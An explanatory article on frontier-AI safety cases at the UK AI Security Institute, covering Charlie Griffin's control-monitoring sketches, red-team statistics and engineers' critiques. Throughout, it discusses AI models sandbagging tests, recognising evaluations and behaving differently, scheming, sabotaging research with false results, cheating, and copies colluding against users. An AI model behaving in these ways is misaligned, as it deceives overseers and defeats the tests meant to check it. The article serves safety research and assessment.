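# Charlie Griffin and AI safety cases at the UK AI Security Institute

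## What a safety case is and what the institute set out to do

Charlie Griffin is a researcher affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. In January and February 2026, he and his co-authors published two safety case sketches on overseeing AI models that may be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developer did not intend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Griffin's sketches are part of an effort that AISI, a research body inside the UK government, began in 2024 to work out what a safety case for frontier AI would look like. Frontier AI refers to general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available.

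### The definition and its parts

AISI took its definition of a safety case from the Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56, which sets safety rules for British defence contractors. The standard's fourth issue, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), requires a contractor to produce "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case for the safety of one system in one application and one environment. The contractor must consider the whole life of the system when writing the case, and must maintain the case for the life of the contract. The argument must also show that the evidence is sufficient, so test results alone are not a safety case. The standard requires more of the argument when the risk is greater, the system more complex or the circumstances less familiar, and frontier AI is high-risk, complex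 and unfamiliar.

The ministry's guidance for project teams, ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the safety case, which starts at the concept stage and grows with the project, from the safety case report, which summarises the case at a milestone. A document that an AI company published on launch day would be a report under this definition.

The UK nuclear industry introduced the first formal safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper by safety engineers at the University of York. The method spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then assurance had mostly meant following design rules, and critics objected that this gave firms little reason to examine whether the system as a whole was safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues recount this history and concede that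 there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

Their paper also illustrates the parts of a safety case with a toy example. The scope is the release of a model to anyone with a free online account, with an AI assistant flagging suspected misuse to staff. The top claim is that the release poses no unacceptable risk, which the example defines as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model is not capable enough to do harm on that scale even if it tried. Each sub-claim is that the model stays below a red line set for a particular dangerous capability. The evidence consists of evaluation results, a report from outside red-teamers (people whose job is to make a safety measure fail), a forecast of how much the model could improve after release, and a record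 of the expert consultation that fixed the red lines. Without that record, nobody could tell whether the red lines are in the right place, even if the evaluation results were sound. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, plus some further training, after which the developer must write a new one.

### Four kinds of argument

The toy example uses only one of the arguments open to a developer. In March 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the possibilities into four categories, and later work at AISI built on their scheme:

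- In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with no safeguards around it.
- In a control argument, the developer grants that an unrestricted model might cause the harm and claims that the safeguards in place would prevent it. The analysis assumes that some models and users are trying their best to cause a catastrophe.
- In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause the harm although it could, because it behaves as intended across a wide range of circumstances.
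- In a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers to vouch for other AI systems, after first showing that the advisers are trustworthy and at least as credible as human decision-makers.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move down this list as models grew more powerful. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, maximum strength and scalability, and gave none the top rating on all three. They recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" to set against the developer's safety case, since a reviewer who reads only the developer's argument may not notice the threats it leaves out.

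### The plan of August 2024

AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced its own programme on 23 August 2024 in a post titled *Safety cases at AISI*. It judged that existing models lacked the capabilities to cause the worst outcomes, such as an irreversible loss of human control, so arguments based on capability tests were good enough for them. The programme focused on later models. AISI thought the science was still too young for anyone to write a full safety case for those, so it proposed to write sketches instead.

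In the institute's terms, a full safety case covers a real system, and all of its evidence exists. In a February 2025 post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a template as a rough argument that a developer can fill in for a particular system, and a sketch as a best guess at how the argument for a particular system would go. A sketch can therefore assume experimental results that nobody has obtained and methods that nobody has invented. AISI still wanted sketches to be detailed, because it thought readers could find holes more easily in a specific argument than in a general one. It accepted that a detailed sketch would apply to fewer systems than a template, and it expected to need both.

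AISI planned to do its own research on how AI safety cases might be structured, to advise and bring together companies, civil society organisations and technical labs working on the same problem, and to informally review and red-team sketches to find their weak points. It was already working with two AI companies that the post does not name, with Apollo Research on evaluations that look inside models, with Redwood Research on control, with the Centre for the Governance of AI on types of evidence, and with another unnamed organisation on automated safety research.

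AISI acknowledged that every known approach to very capable systems depended on open scientific questions, so any sketch would have to assume answers. A developer would also have trouble using negative evidence, because a red team's failure to break a safeguard suggests that the safeguard works only if the team was competent and had good reason to try, and the developer has to argue for that too. Researchers disagreed about whether capable models would try to subvert safety measures, whether people could supervise systems more able than themselves, whether formal proofs of safety were practical, and whether progress would stall before severe risks arrived. AISI saw this disagreement as a reason to start, because a published argument gives people something specific to dispute. It did not expect any sketch written in 2024 to justify high confidence.

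### From a top claim to a test score

In November 2024, the institute followed with its first published template, *Safety case template for frontier AI*, written jointly with the Centre for the Governance of AI. In it, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They chose cyberattacks because the near-term risk was fairly well understood, and inability because developers were already relying on it, mostly without saying so, whenever they cited a capability test as a sign of safety.

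The template uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. The writer either breaks a claim into narrower ones (decomposition) or replaces it with a claim about something similar that is easier to test (substitution). Either step usually comes with a side-claim that the step is justified. The writer also records "defeaters", possible facts that would break the link between a claim and its evidence.

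The branch on cyber risk begins with the claim that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable", because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably and a figure would suggest more rigour than the field had. (The toy example with its one in ten million had appeared a month earlier, and two of its authors also worked on the template.)

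The claim first splits into claims about conventional and novel attacks. A developer cannot test a model on an attack that nobody has thought of, so the evidence on novel attacks consists of arrangements for after release: monitoring, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. The paper lists two defeaters: harm could occur before monitoring detects it, and developers have strong incentives not to withdraw their own product.

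The argument for conventional attacks takes more steps. The developer draws up risk models, each with a threat actor, a means of harm and a target. In the paper's example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. Only the easiest risk models strictly need testing, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. The AI model counts as helping if it raises the non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier of attacker.

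The developer then replaces real infrastructure with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. One set of exercises covers finding vulnerabilities and another covers exploiting them. The developer can now test a specific claim, for instance that the model did not score above the apprentice baseline on the discovery exercises. Setting that baseline requires measuring how non-experts and apprentices perform without the model, and the authors acknowledge that volunteers in a study may not have the motives or constraints of real attackers. They also list as a defeater that evaluators may be tempted to pick exercises on which the model does badly.

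The lowest level of the safety case contains the test scores and an argument that they reflect what the model can really do. A score could be too low because the evaluators made too little effort. The evidence against this is a documented search for better prompts and tools, further training on the task, and an independent review of the transcripts. A score could also be too low because the model underperformed on purpose. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models and relied mainly on the further training to rule it out, though they noted that this training can fail to bring out a hidden ability. In two places they claim to have listed every relevant factor, but they mark both claims as assumptions and offer no evidence for them.

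Most of the doubt concerns the use of exercises in place of real attacks, and it matters more as models improve. A small error in the threshold would not change the verdict on a model that scores far below it, but could change the verdict on a model just below it. AISI acknowledges this in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a post published with the paper, and says that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. The paper contains no results for an actual model. AISI presented it as a proof of concept and invited developers to fill it in. The York engineers later criticised it in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

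### When the model is capable of the harm

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers a situation in which the developer can no longer argue that its AI system is incapable of causing harm. The hypothetical system is a slightly superhuman research agent that works inside an AI company and could sabotage the company's research, for example by producing false results. The developer has to argue that it will not. In Clymer and colleagues' scheme this is a trustworthiness argument, though the sketch uses the word "alignment".

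The developer trains the system through debate. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a human judge decides who is right, and the systems receive rewards accordingly. The hope is that honesty turns out to be the winning strategy. Four claims carry the argument:

1. Training has brought the system close to the equilibrium of the game, where neither debater could do better by changing its policy.
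2. Near that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising past a slightly larger fraction ε.
4. In this particular setting, an error rate of ε cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome.

The fourth claim depends on a calculation. Suppose effective sabotage takes Z bad actions and the agent performs n actions before its computing environment is reset. The expected number of errors is then at most εn, and Z must be far enough above εn that the agent is very unlikely to reach it. The authors treat each error as if a competent adversary had chosen it. If one or two errors could do great damage, Z is tiny and the argument fails, so they restrict the sketch to low-stakes settings.

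The underlying evidence in the cyber template is mainly test scores, whereas much of it here is mathematical. The first claim needs a proof that debaters with realistic computing power can reach the equilibrium, and the second needs a proof that the game gives the same answers as an exhaustive debate that would take far too much computation to run. Experiments play a smaller part, for example trial debates that measure how often human judges make mistakes. The paper describes this as the first safety case sketch to rest centrally on theory about training instead of evaluation results.

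Much of that theory does not exist yet. The authors leave two boxes for evidence blank and call the reasoning behind one of them "mostly a hunch". A theorem they cite on how quickly such equilibria can be computed applies to a simpler class of game. They know of no robust way to show that a model has not held back good moves during training, and they call this a major gap. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques, and nobody could responsibly deploy a system based on it. Griffin is one of the eight people they thank for comments.

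The sketch was more useful for choosing research problems. In an April 2025 talk, *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025) explained that AISI's new alignment team would break a safety claim into smaller problems until each was a precise theoretical statement or a clean evaluation, then fund many attempts at each in parallel. The team wanted a list of questions to research, whereas a defence contractor working under Defence Standard 00-56 writes a safety case so that someone can decide whether to accept a system.

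### One team becomes several

Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both the template and the debate sketch, joined AISI from Google DeepMind in April 2024 as a research director and later became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), which he wrote as he prepared to leave, he recalls that the institute set up a Safety Case Team shortly after he joined and later split it into several teams. He explains that the work differs depending on how far a risk has already materialised. Developers broadly agree on how people might misuse models for biological attacks and have safeguards in place, so AISI can concentrate on breaking them. Loss of control is more disputed. When AISI began its research on control, no developer had control measures running, so researchers had to simulate the defences before they could attack them. Irving adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have since deployed monitors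 of this kind. He calls alignment "subtler still" and does not consider any single approach all that likely to succeed.

This is one insider's recollection and gives no date for the split, but the institute's published plans are consistent with it. AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, dated May 2025 and still on the institute's website in June 2026, has separate sections for safeguards, control and alignment but none for safety cases. It describes safety cases as conceptual research that runs across the teams working on solutions and helps them decide which experiments to do first. The control team drafts sketches to find gaps in existing approaches and to see how the arguments would have to change for more capable systems. The alignment team uses them to find where evidence is missing, and a team that studies autonomous systems uses them to work out which future capabilities would make today's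 safeguards obsolete. AISI announced further sketches in both the control and alignment sections, and Griffin's two appeared in early 2026.

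## Griffin's two sketches and the argument they make

*Practical challenges of control monitoring in frontier AI deployments*, a collaboration between Google DeepMind and AISI, appeared in January 2026. Its authors are David Lindner, Charlie Griffin, Tomek Korbak, Roland Zimmermann, Geoffrey Irving, Sebastian Farquhar and Alan Cooney. They ask what a safety argument that rests on monitoring has to cover in real deployments.

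The other sketch, *When can we trust untrusted monitoring?*, dates from February 2026 and is only partly an AISI paper. Nelson Gardner-Challis, Jonathan Bostock, Georgiy Kozhevnikov and Morgan Sinclaire did the research for the 2025 round of LASR Labs, a London programme for technical AI safety research. Joan Velja and Griffin supervised them. The team states the assumptions a developer would have to make to rely on one unproven model to oversee another. Griffin had posted calls for applicants to LASR Labs in April and October 2024, and posted about the finished paper on 10 March 2026.

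Griffin is an author of only two papers in AISI's safety case programme. He is the second-named author of one and helped to supervise the other. He is not an author of the inability template, the debate sketch, the sketch on safeguards against misuse or the first control sketch.

Both sketches are control arguments, so each depends on a claim that the safeguards around the model will hold. Evidence for this claim might come from red teaming, an example AISI gave in its 2024 plan. If a red team tries and fails to break the safeguards before deployment, the developer infers that the system will be safe in use. Developers draw similar inferences from many other kinds of test.

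### An invented example

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to work on its internal software, with safeguards around it. Before switching the agent on, the company runs 300 trials in which a red team tries to get a harmful action past the safeguards. Every attempt fails. The company concludes that the safeguards would fail less than 1% of the time in use. It needs four premises to get there:

1. The trials resemble the conditions in which the agent will work.
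2. The red team was able enough, and tried hard enough, to find a weakness.
3. 300 passes are enough to support the figure of 1%.
4. Nothing that matters to the result changes after deployment.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that most pre-release tests cover too few situations, that evaluators often choose prompts because they are likely to cause failures, and that models can often tell they are being tested. To get closer to real use, the team took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in those replies as a forecast and checked it against the real rate after release. The study drew on about 1.3 million conversations.

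The forecasts generally came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for a form of cheating the team calls "calculator hacking", which was predicted to occur 1.7 times per 100,000 but actually occurred 35.2 times, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to mismatches between the simulated environment and the real one, which engineers may be able to fix. On average, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

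Conditions for forecasting were good here because the setting was ordinary chat, logs were plentiful and much of the misbehaviour was common enough to count. A company deploying a new kind of agent may have no logs from an earlier one, and the failure it fears most may never have happened.

A developer can also describe the deployment too loosely for anyone to judge how closely the tests resemble it. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or deliberately hiding misaligned aims from the people who test or oversee it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found that the test results moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities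 in deployment. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees.

Models may also recognise tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research indicating that frontier models, when asked, can distinguish test transcripts from real ones well above chance. Changing a model's awareness of being tested can change how safely it behaves, but the size and even the direction of the effect vary from model to model, so a developer cannot apply a standard correction to the test results. In one set of experiments on open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing explicit statements of awareness had small effects at most. Replaying real conversations helps, because Williams and colleagues found that models judged the replays to be tests about as rarely as they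 judged real traffic to be tests.

### Is the red team good enough?

AISI wanted control cases to specify the deployment environment, the safeguards and the limits on the red team, including whether the team may refine its attempts against the model over several rounds. These details affect how strongly a red team's failure supports the safeguards. For example, 300 failed attempts to break them would be stronger evidence if the team had six months rather than one afternoon.

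For misuse by people, a developer can at least report who tried to get past its safeguards and for how long. Joshua Clymer, who led the 2024 paper that sorted safety arguments into four kinds, gives an example in emailed answers published in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. He writes that Anthropic's safeguards held up against thousands of hours of work by fairly skilled contractors, and he thinks companies could offer high assurance against this kind of risk. The contractors are a reasonable stand-in for the people the safeguards are supposed to stop.

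A stand-in for a misaligned model is harder to find. Human testers may be less able than the model in relevant ways, and they do not know what it knows. The developer could have another model play the attacker, but would then have to show that this model was really trying. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging, and Barrett and colleagues list the lack of any proof that it is not happening among the gaps in DeepMind's case. A developer can pay human testers for each weakness they find, but it is much less clear how to give a model a comparable reason to try.

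### What 300 passes can support

If the true failure rate were 1% and the trials were independent, the chance that all 300 would pass would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A rate of 1% or more would therefore rarely produce the result the company saw. As a rule of thumb, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

The chance that the failure rate is 1% also depends on what the company had reason to believe beforehand, so it can be higher than 5%. Someone who first thought there was a 90% chance that the rate was 1%, and a 10% chance that the system never fails, should still put about 31% on the 1% rate after seeing 300 passes.

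The calculation also breaks down easily. The table shows the chance of a clean result for the same 300 trials under different conditions.

| Condition | Chance that all 300 trials pass |
|---|---|
| True rate 1%, independent trials | 5% |
| True rate 1%, but only 30 different scenarios, each run in ten versions that the agent treats alike | 74% |
| True rate 1% in use, but the agent recognises nine trials in ten and never fails in those | 74% |
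| True rate 1% in use, but the agent recognises every trial and never fails in any | 100% |
| True rate 1 in 100,000, independent trials | 99.7% |

With ten versions of each scenario, the company effectively has 30 observations, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to nearly 10%. It can fix this by writing more scenarios that differ in ways that matter. DeepMind's case had a milder form of the problem, since Barrett and colleagues judged its tests for stealth to be less independent than their number suggested. If the agent recognises every trial, 300,000 passes would be as uninformative as 300, and the company would have to change the tests themselves.

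The last row shows the situation that worries Clymer, who points out that a problem can be too rare to show up in testing and still common enough to occur in deployment. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an agent will fail about ten times in a million tasks. By the rule of thumb, the company would need around 300,000 clean trials to rule out a higher rate. Even 1 in 100,000 is far too high if one failure could be catastrophic.

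So far the example counts failures of one kind. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) consider a developer who fixes each kind of failure as it appears and worries about the kinds that haven't appeared yet. They want to bound R, the probability that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. The classic Good-Turing estimate, published in 1953, is the share of observations whose kind has appeared exactly once. If six kinds of failure appeared once each in 300 sessions, the estimate of R would be 6/300, or 2%.

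The developer will want to check the results as they come in and stop when they are good enough. An ordinary 95% limit does not allow for this, because repeated checking gives the developer many chances to stop on a lucky result. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit on R that remains valid at every check. The developer chooses a tolerance ε and an error rate α, and stops when the limit falls below ε. The probability that R is below ε at that point is at least 1 − α.

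That guarantee holds only if the test inputs are independent draws from the fixed mix of tasks the system will meet in use. Li and colleagues extend the method to tests drawn from a different mix, but the developer has to know how the two differ. The method partly answers the complaint in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety. It quantifies the risk of failures nobody has seen, provided that the tests resemble deployment.

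### Does the result last?

A model's failure rate can change after release even if the developer doesn't change the model. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next. They caution that OpenAI had also changed the system prompts (its standing instructions to the model) during those periods, which makes the cause hard to isolate. The old test result applies less well whether users or instructions caused the drift, so the cause hardly matters for a safety case. The company in the example would have the same problem if it gave its agent a new tool in the second month.

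New models are a further problem. Under the policy in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, if a model stays below an alert threshold, the result also clears models developed before the next scheduled round of tests. Barrett and colleagues object that situational awareness, a model's understanding of its own circumstances, makes a product more useful, as do some of the skills behind stealth. DeepMind will therefore be working to build abilities that the safety case relies on its models lacking. Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case state which observations would invalidate it. DeepMind could do this by listing changes that require new tests, such as new tools, wider access or a new model.

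The calculation's assumption that failures are independent can also be false in deployment. Clymer worries that one copy of a model might turn against its users and persuade other copies to do the same. One rare event could then lead to many other failures, so the expected number of failures would no longer be the failure rate multiplied by the number of tasks.

### The objection about adversaries

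Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised a more basic objection in 2024 in *Buck's Shortform*, his thread of short notes. Safety cases come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where the difficulty is managing a very complicated system. AI companies want to use them for risks that involve an adversary, either a person or the AI itself, and an adversary can wait until an inspection is over before acting. Shlegeris knew of attempts to adapt safety cases to security, but considered them experimental and not generally recommended. He added that engineers understand the many parts of an aircraft and can test them, whereas an AI system is a fairly simple arrangement around a component that is hard to understand.

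An adversary undermines several of the company's premises at once. It can behave well in trials and misbehave later, at a time it chooses. And if someone is picking tasks to cause a failure, there is no fixed mix of tasks to sample from.

Adam Scholl replied that developers' inability to keep AI systems from becoming adversarial is "a skill issue, not an inherent property of the domain". Alignment research was supposed to teach developers how to prevent this. Shlegeris partly agreed. He wrote that he had taken for granted that developers must analyse AIs as adversaries, and that in theory a safety case need not do so.

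Another commenter, Orpheus16, thought the analogy with engineering was irrelevant. Orpheus16 argued that requiring companies to show that their risks were acceptably low would give them a reason to do more safety research and make the race between them somewhat less dangerous. Shlegeris replied that advocates should then stop citing standard practice in high-stakes industries, because as far as he knew the industries that face adversaries do not work this way.

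Scholl's reply does little to help Griffin's sketches, which start from the possibility that the model is already misaligned. Shlegeris has worked on control himself, assuming that the AI consistently tries to subvert safety measures, so his complaint is about borrowing the format and reputation of safety engineering. The closest precedent is in computer security. In *From Safety Cases to Security Cases*, Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) report that security specialists had not used security cases widely, although guidance existed and there had been "some promising experiments". With only those few experiments to go on, they thought the differences between safety and security did not look insurmountable, which is some encouragement to try.

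## How safety engineers judged the programme

Shlegeris, who works outside safety engineering, objected to AI researchers borrowing from it. A related complaint came from within the field in 2026, when Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York presented *Clear, Compelling Arguments* at a conference on safe and ethical AI. They support safety cases for frontier AI, but argue that AI researchers adopted the name and format from safety engineering without much of its method.

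### The argument about borrowing

Feakins and his co-authors reconstruct the reasoning behind the AI work as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries already use safety cases.
2. Those industries therefore have techniques that would be useful for frontier AI.
3. So AI developers should use safety cases too.

They add that if AI researchers carry over none of the relevant techniques, the second step no longer supports the third. In that case, they suggest that researchers find another description for presenting evidence at release. They trace the reasoning to two founding papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, which both introduce the safety case by pointing to the industries that use it.

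The condition does not apply if read strictly, because the York team acknowledges that every work it surveyed draws on safety engineering in some form. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that the missing techniques are the ones that make safety cases work. That is hard to establish, since there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work at all. AISI also had a reason for writing safety cases that does not depend on other industries. Writing an argument down makes it easier to dispute it and to see how it might fail for future systems.

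### Decisions made before release

The main criticism is that AI safety cases start too late. Safety engineers want through-life assurance, from first design to retirement. Feakins and colleagues think AI researchers mostly begin with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aerospace, where manufacturers test for bird strikes, but an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development rather than because it passed a test.

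For a frontier model, the earlier decisions might include filtering information about weapons out of the training data. Managers might also consider the risks of a new architecture that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

The York team names four works that cover development in little detail or not at all, including the cyber template and *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (2025). In the latter, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at AISI propose a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues object that splitting the stages hides how decisions in one affect the others. They also read Hilton and colleagues as implying that evidence about a company's organisation and training culture matters only for less capable systems, and argue that such evidence may matter more as capability rises.

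The charge is accurate for the template. Goemans and colleagues wrote that they were focusing on deployment decisions, that other decisions, such as whether to train a model, mattered too, and that a case covering every risk across the lifecycle did not seem feasible in 2024. The charge is less accurate for the programme as a whole. In its August 2024 plan, AISI defined a safety case as covering a "training or deployment context", and the debate sketch is largely an argument about training. The York team includes that sketch in its survey but does not name it when making this charge.

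### A claim with no argument under it

Feakins and colleagues make a more specific criticism of the cyber template's branch on novel attacks. In that branch, Goemans and colleagues claim that the AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, and they cite the arrangements for after release as evidence. Feakins and colleagues object that the template attaches this evidence directly to the claim, without explaining why the evidence would establish it.

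Every branch in this notation must end with evidence attached directly to a claim, as the branches of the York team's own diagram do. But this claim is too broad to be the last one on its branch. Monitoring detects an attack only after it has started, so even perfect monitoring would not show that the risk is zero.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) had already expanded the branch with invented figures to show what the missing steps might look like. The developer claims that it can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Detection takes at most one day, revising the safety case at most five, and the shutdown at most one. A side-claim states that each step follows the last without delay. The developer then argues that an AI-enabled attack would not cause more than $1 billion of harm in seven days, because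 no earlier novel attack caused losses on that scale in the seven days after its detection.

A reviewer can now dispute particular steps. Barrett, Fox and colleagues give two examples of possible defeaters: evidence that earlier novel attacks went unnoticed for many weeks, and evidence that decision-makers had ignored the shutdown procedure under pressure to keep the system online. Another weakness is that the $1 billion comparison counts only losses after the attack is detected. The group does not claim that its expanded argument is strong. The York team cites this work as something to build on but does not mention that it expands the branch they criticise.

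### Hazards and "paper safety"

Feakins and colleagues define a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous event as an event that can cause harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. At a nuclear plant, the radioactive material would be a hazard and a spill would be a hazardous event. Engineers define the system and list its hazards before they argue that it is safe.

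Feakins and colleagues at York find it unclear how AI researchers choose which hazards to consider. Clymer and colleagues limited their framework to catastrophes, meaning billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, while Buhl and colleagues considered a broader range. Goal misspecification occurs when developers train a model towards a goal that differs from the one they meant. The York team asks whether this counts as a hazard in every case, only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, or only in a superintelligent model that is scheming, and who gets to decide.

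Their own definition answers part of this, because a potential source of harm is a hazard even if the harm is small. A severity threshold only determines which risks a particular safety case covers. Goemans and colleagues also allowed for other risks by making cyber risk one branch of a larger case in their template. The larger case needs a further claim that the list of risks is complete and that risks acceptable individually are also acceptable together. They suggest supporting this claim with outside assessments or established hazard analysis methods, but they put it outside the scope of the paper, so the work the York team is asking for remains undone.

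Without that work, a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a system. The York team draws on Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan, and sees a similar worry in Ryan Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases harm developers' reasoning. The team thinks AI researchers could produce rubber stamps by accident, but doesn't accuse them of wanting to.

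The remedy is to base the safety case on a record of risk management. A developer first tries to eliminate a hazard. If that is impossible, it reduces the probability or severity of the harm. Whatever remains is residual risk, and a named risk owner must either accept it or spend more on reducing it.

The York team works through an example involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model's training data contains relevant information, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model on human feedback, which is an imperfect fix, and then adds deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner might also have to accept that training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic.

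British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means the risk owner may stop reducing it when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Feakins and colleagues note that an existential catastrophe would seem to have infinite severity, which would make even a negligible chance of it an infinite risk. They offer ALARP as a way to ease this problem, but it is hard to see how it does. If the loss is infinite, any reduction in its probability is worth more than any finite cost, so the developer can never stop. Someone first has to put a finite value on the loss, which ALARP does not provide.

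### The York team's alternative

The paper ends with a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, a format that military and aerospace engineers use to lay out safety arguments. The top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The two hazardous events below it are deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing others, and CBRN capabilities. Under each event are goals for controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, each with evidence attached.

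This puts the through-life principle into practice, because a developer with nothing to enter under development would have a visible gap, but it does not improve the evidence. The York team takes its evidence from existing AI safety research, including AISI's debate sketch, which AISI's own researchers did not consider a strong argument with current techniques. The team also cites research in which deliberative alignment cut the measured rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and suggests that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. But these rates were measured in tests, and a model that recognises tests may behave differently in use. The diagram is also a sketch that covers two of many possible hazardous events, and the team presents it as a basis for later work.

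The paper's appendix gives an illustrative list of 13 works, which includes neither of Griffin's sketches. The latest works listed date from 2025, before his sketches appeared, so the paper's criticism applies to his work only by extension.

The criticism about timing is the easiest to apply to Griffin's work. His control arguments concern the safeguards around a model, but a reviewer from York would also want to know what the developer did during training to make misalignment less likely. The sketches could still be useful in the York diagram, mainly in the deployment branch under deceptive alignment. The developer would need separate evidence for the rest of the safety case.

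### Do the charges apply to sketches?

AISI never presented its documents as finished safety cases. In its 2024 plan, it wrote that it was unsure how much formal structure was appropriate for AI, and that it expected the crucial details to depend on scientific debate about experiments under any structure. Buhl and colleagues wrote that their example was only illustrative and might not be sufficient or sound even for near-term systems. This answers the complaint about missing steps in the cyber template well, because a sketch is supposed to have gaps that readers can find.

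It answers the complaint about through-life design less well. The York team calls the AI work "immensely influential" and notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to it in their safety frameworks. If companies copy the outline of a sketch, they may copy its omissions too. The team also credits the AI researchers' evaluation methods with significant rigour and thinks they could form important parts of safety evaluation more generally.

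The York team wants closer collaboration between the two fields, which had already worked together to some extent. AISI was talking to system-safety researchers in 2024, and Goemans and colleagues thanked Robin Bloomfield, who helped develop the notation they used, for feedback on the template.

### How confident can a developer be?

Bloomfield and John Rushby also developed Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett, Fox and colleagues applied to the cyber template. A developer using it first builds a logically valid argument, then searches for defeaters and assesses any remaining doubts. The developer can also assign a probability to each element and combine these into an overall confidence in the top-level claim.

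The seven-day claim has seven elements: evidence for each of its three steps, a side-claim for each step that the evidence is relevant, and a side-claim that the steps follow without delay. If the elements are independent and each holds with probability p, confidence in the whole claim is p⁷, so 95% confidence requires a p of about 99.3%. A more cautious method subtracts the doubt about each element from 1, which gives 7p − 6 and requires almost the same p. If confidence in each element were 95%, the product would be only 70%. A full safety case is much larger, and 70 independent elements at 99.3% each would give about 61%.

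These figures can be too pessimistic. The same staff and budget may support both monitoring and shutdown, so the claims may tend to succeed or fail together, which the multiplication does not account for. A more thorough argument also scores worse because every extra claim adds some doubt, but two different lines of evidence for the same claim could raise confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues agree. In another study that the group cites, researchers interviewed 19 safety practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

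Barrett, Fox and colleagues polled 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, over several rounds to estimate how likely the template's defeaters were to hold. The resulting estimates were 71% for cyber risks outpacing monitoring and 67% for developers having incentives not to shut a model down. Repeated runs gave similar answers, so the method is reproducible, but it may not be accurate because copies of one model miss the same things.

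Assurance 2.0 requires the developer to assess the risk from each remaining doubt, including doubt about whether monitoring would catch a novel attack. To do that, the developer would need to know how likely and how harmful the attack was, but it can't know either if nobody has imagined the attack. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest putting more weight on resilience, so that the argument depends less on foreseeing the attack.

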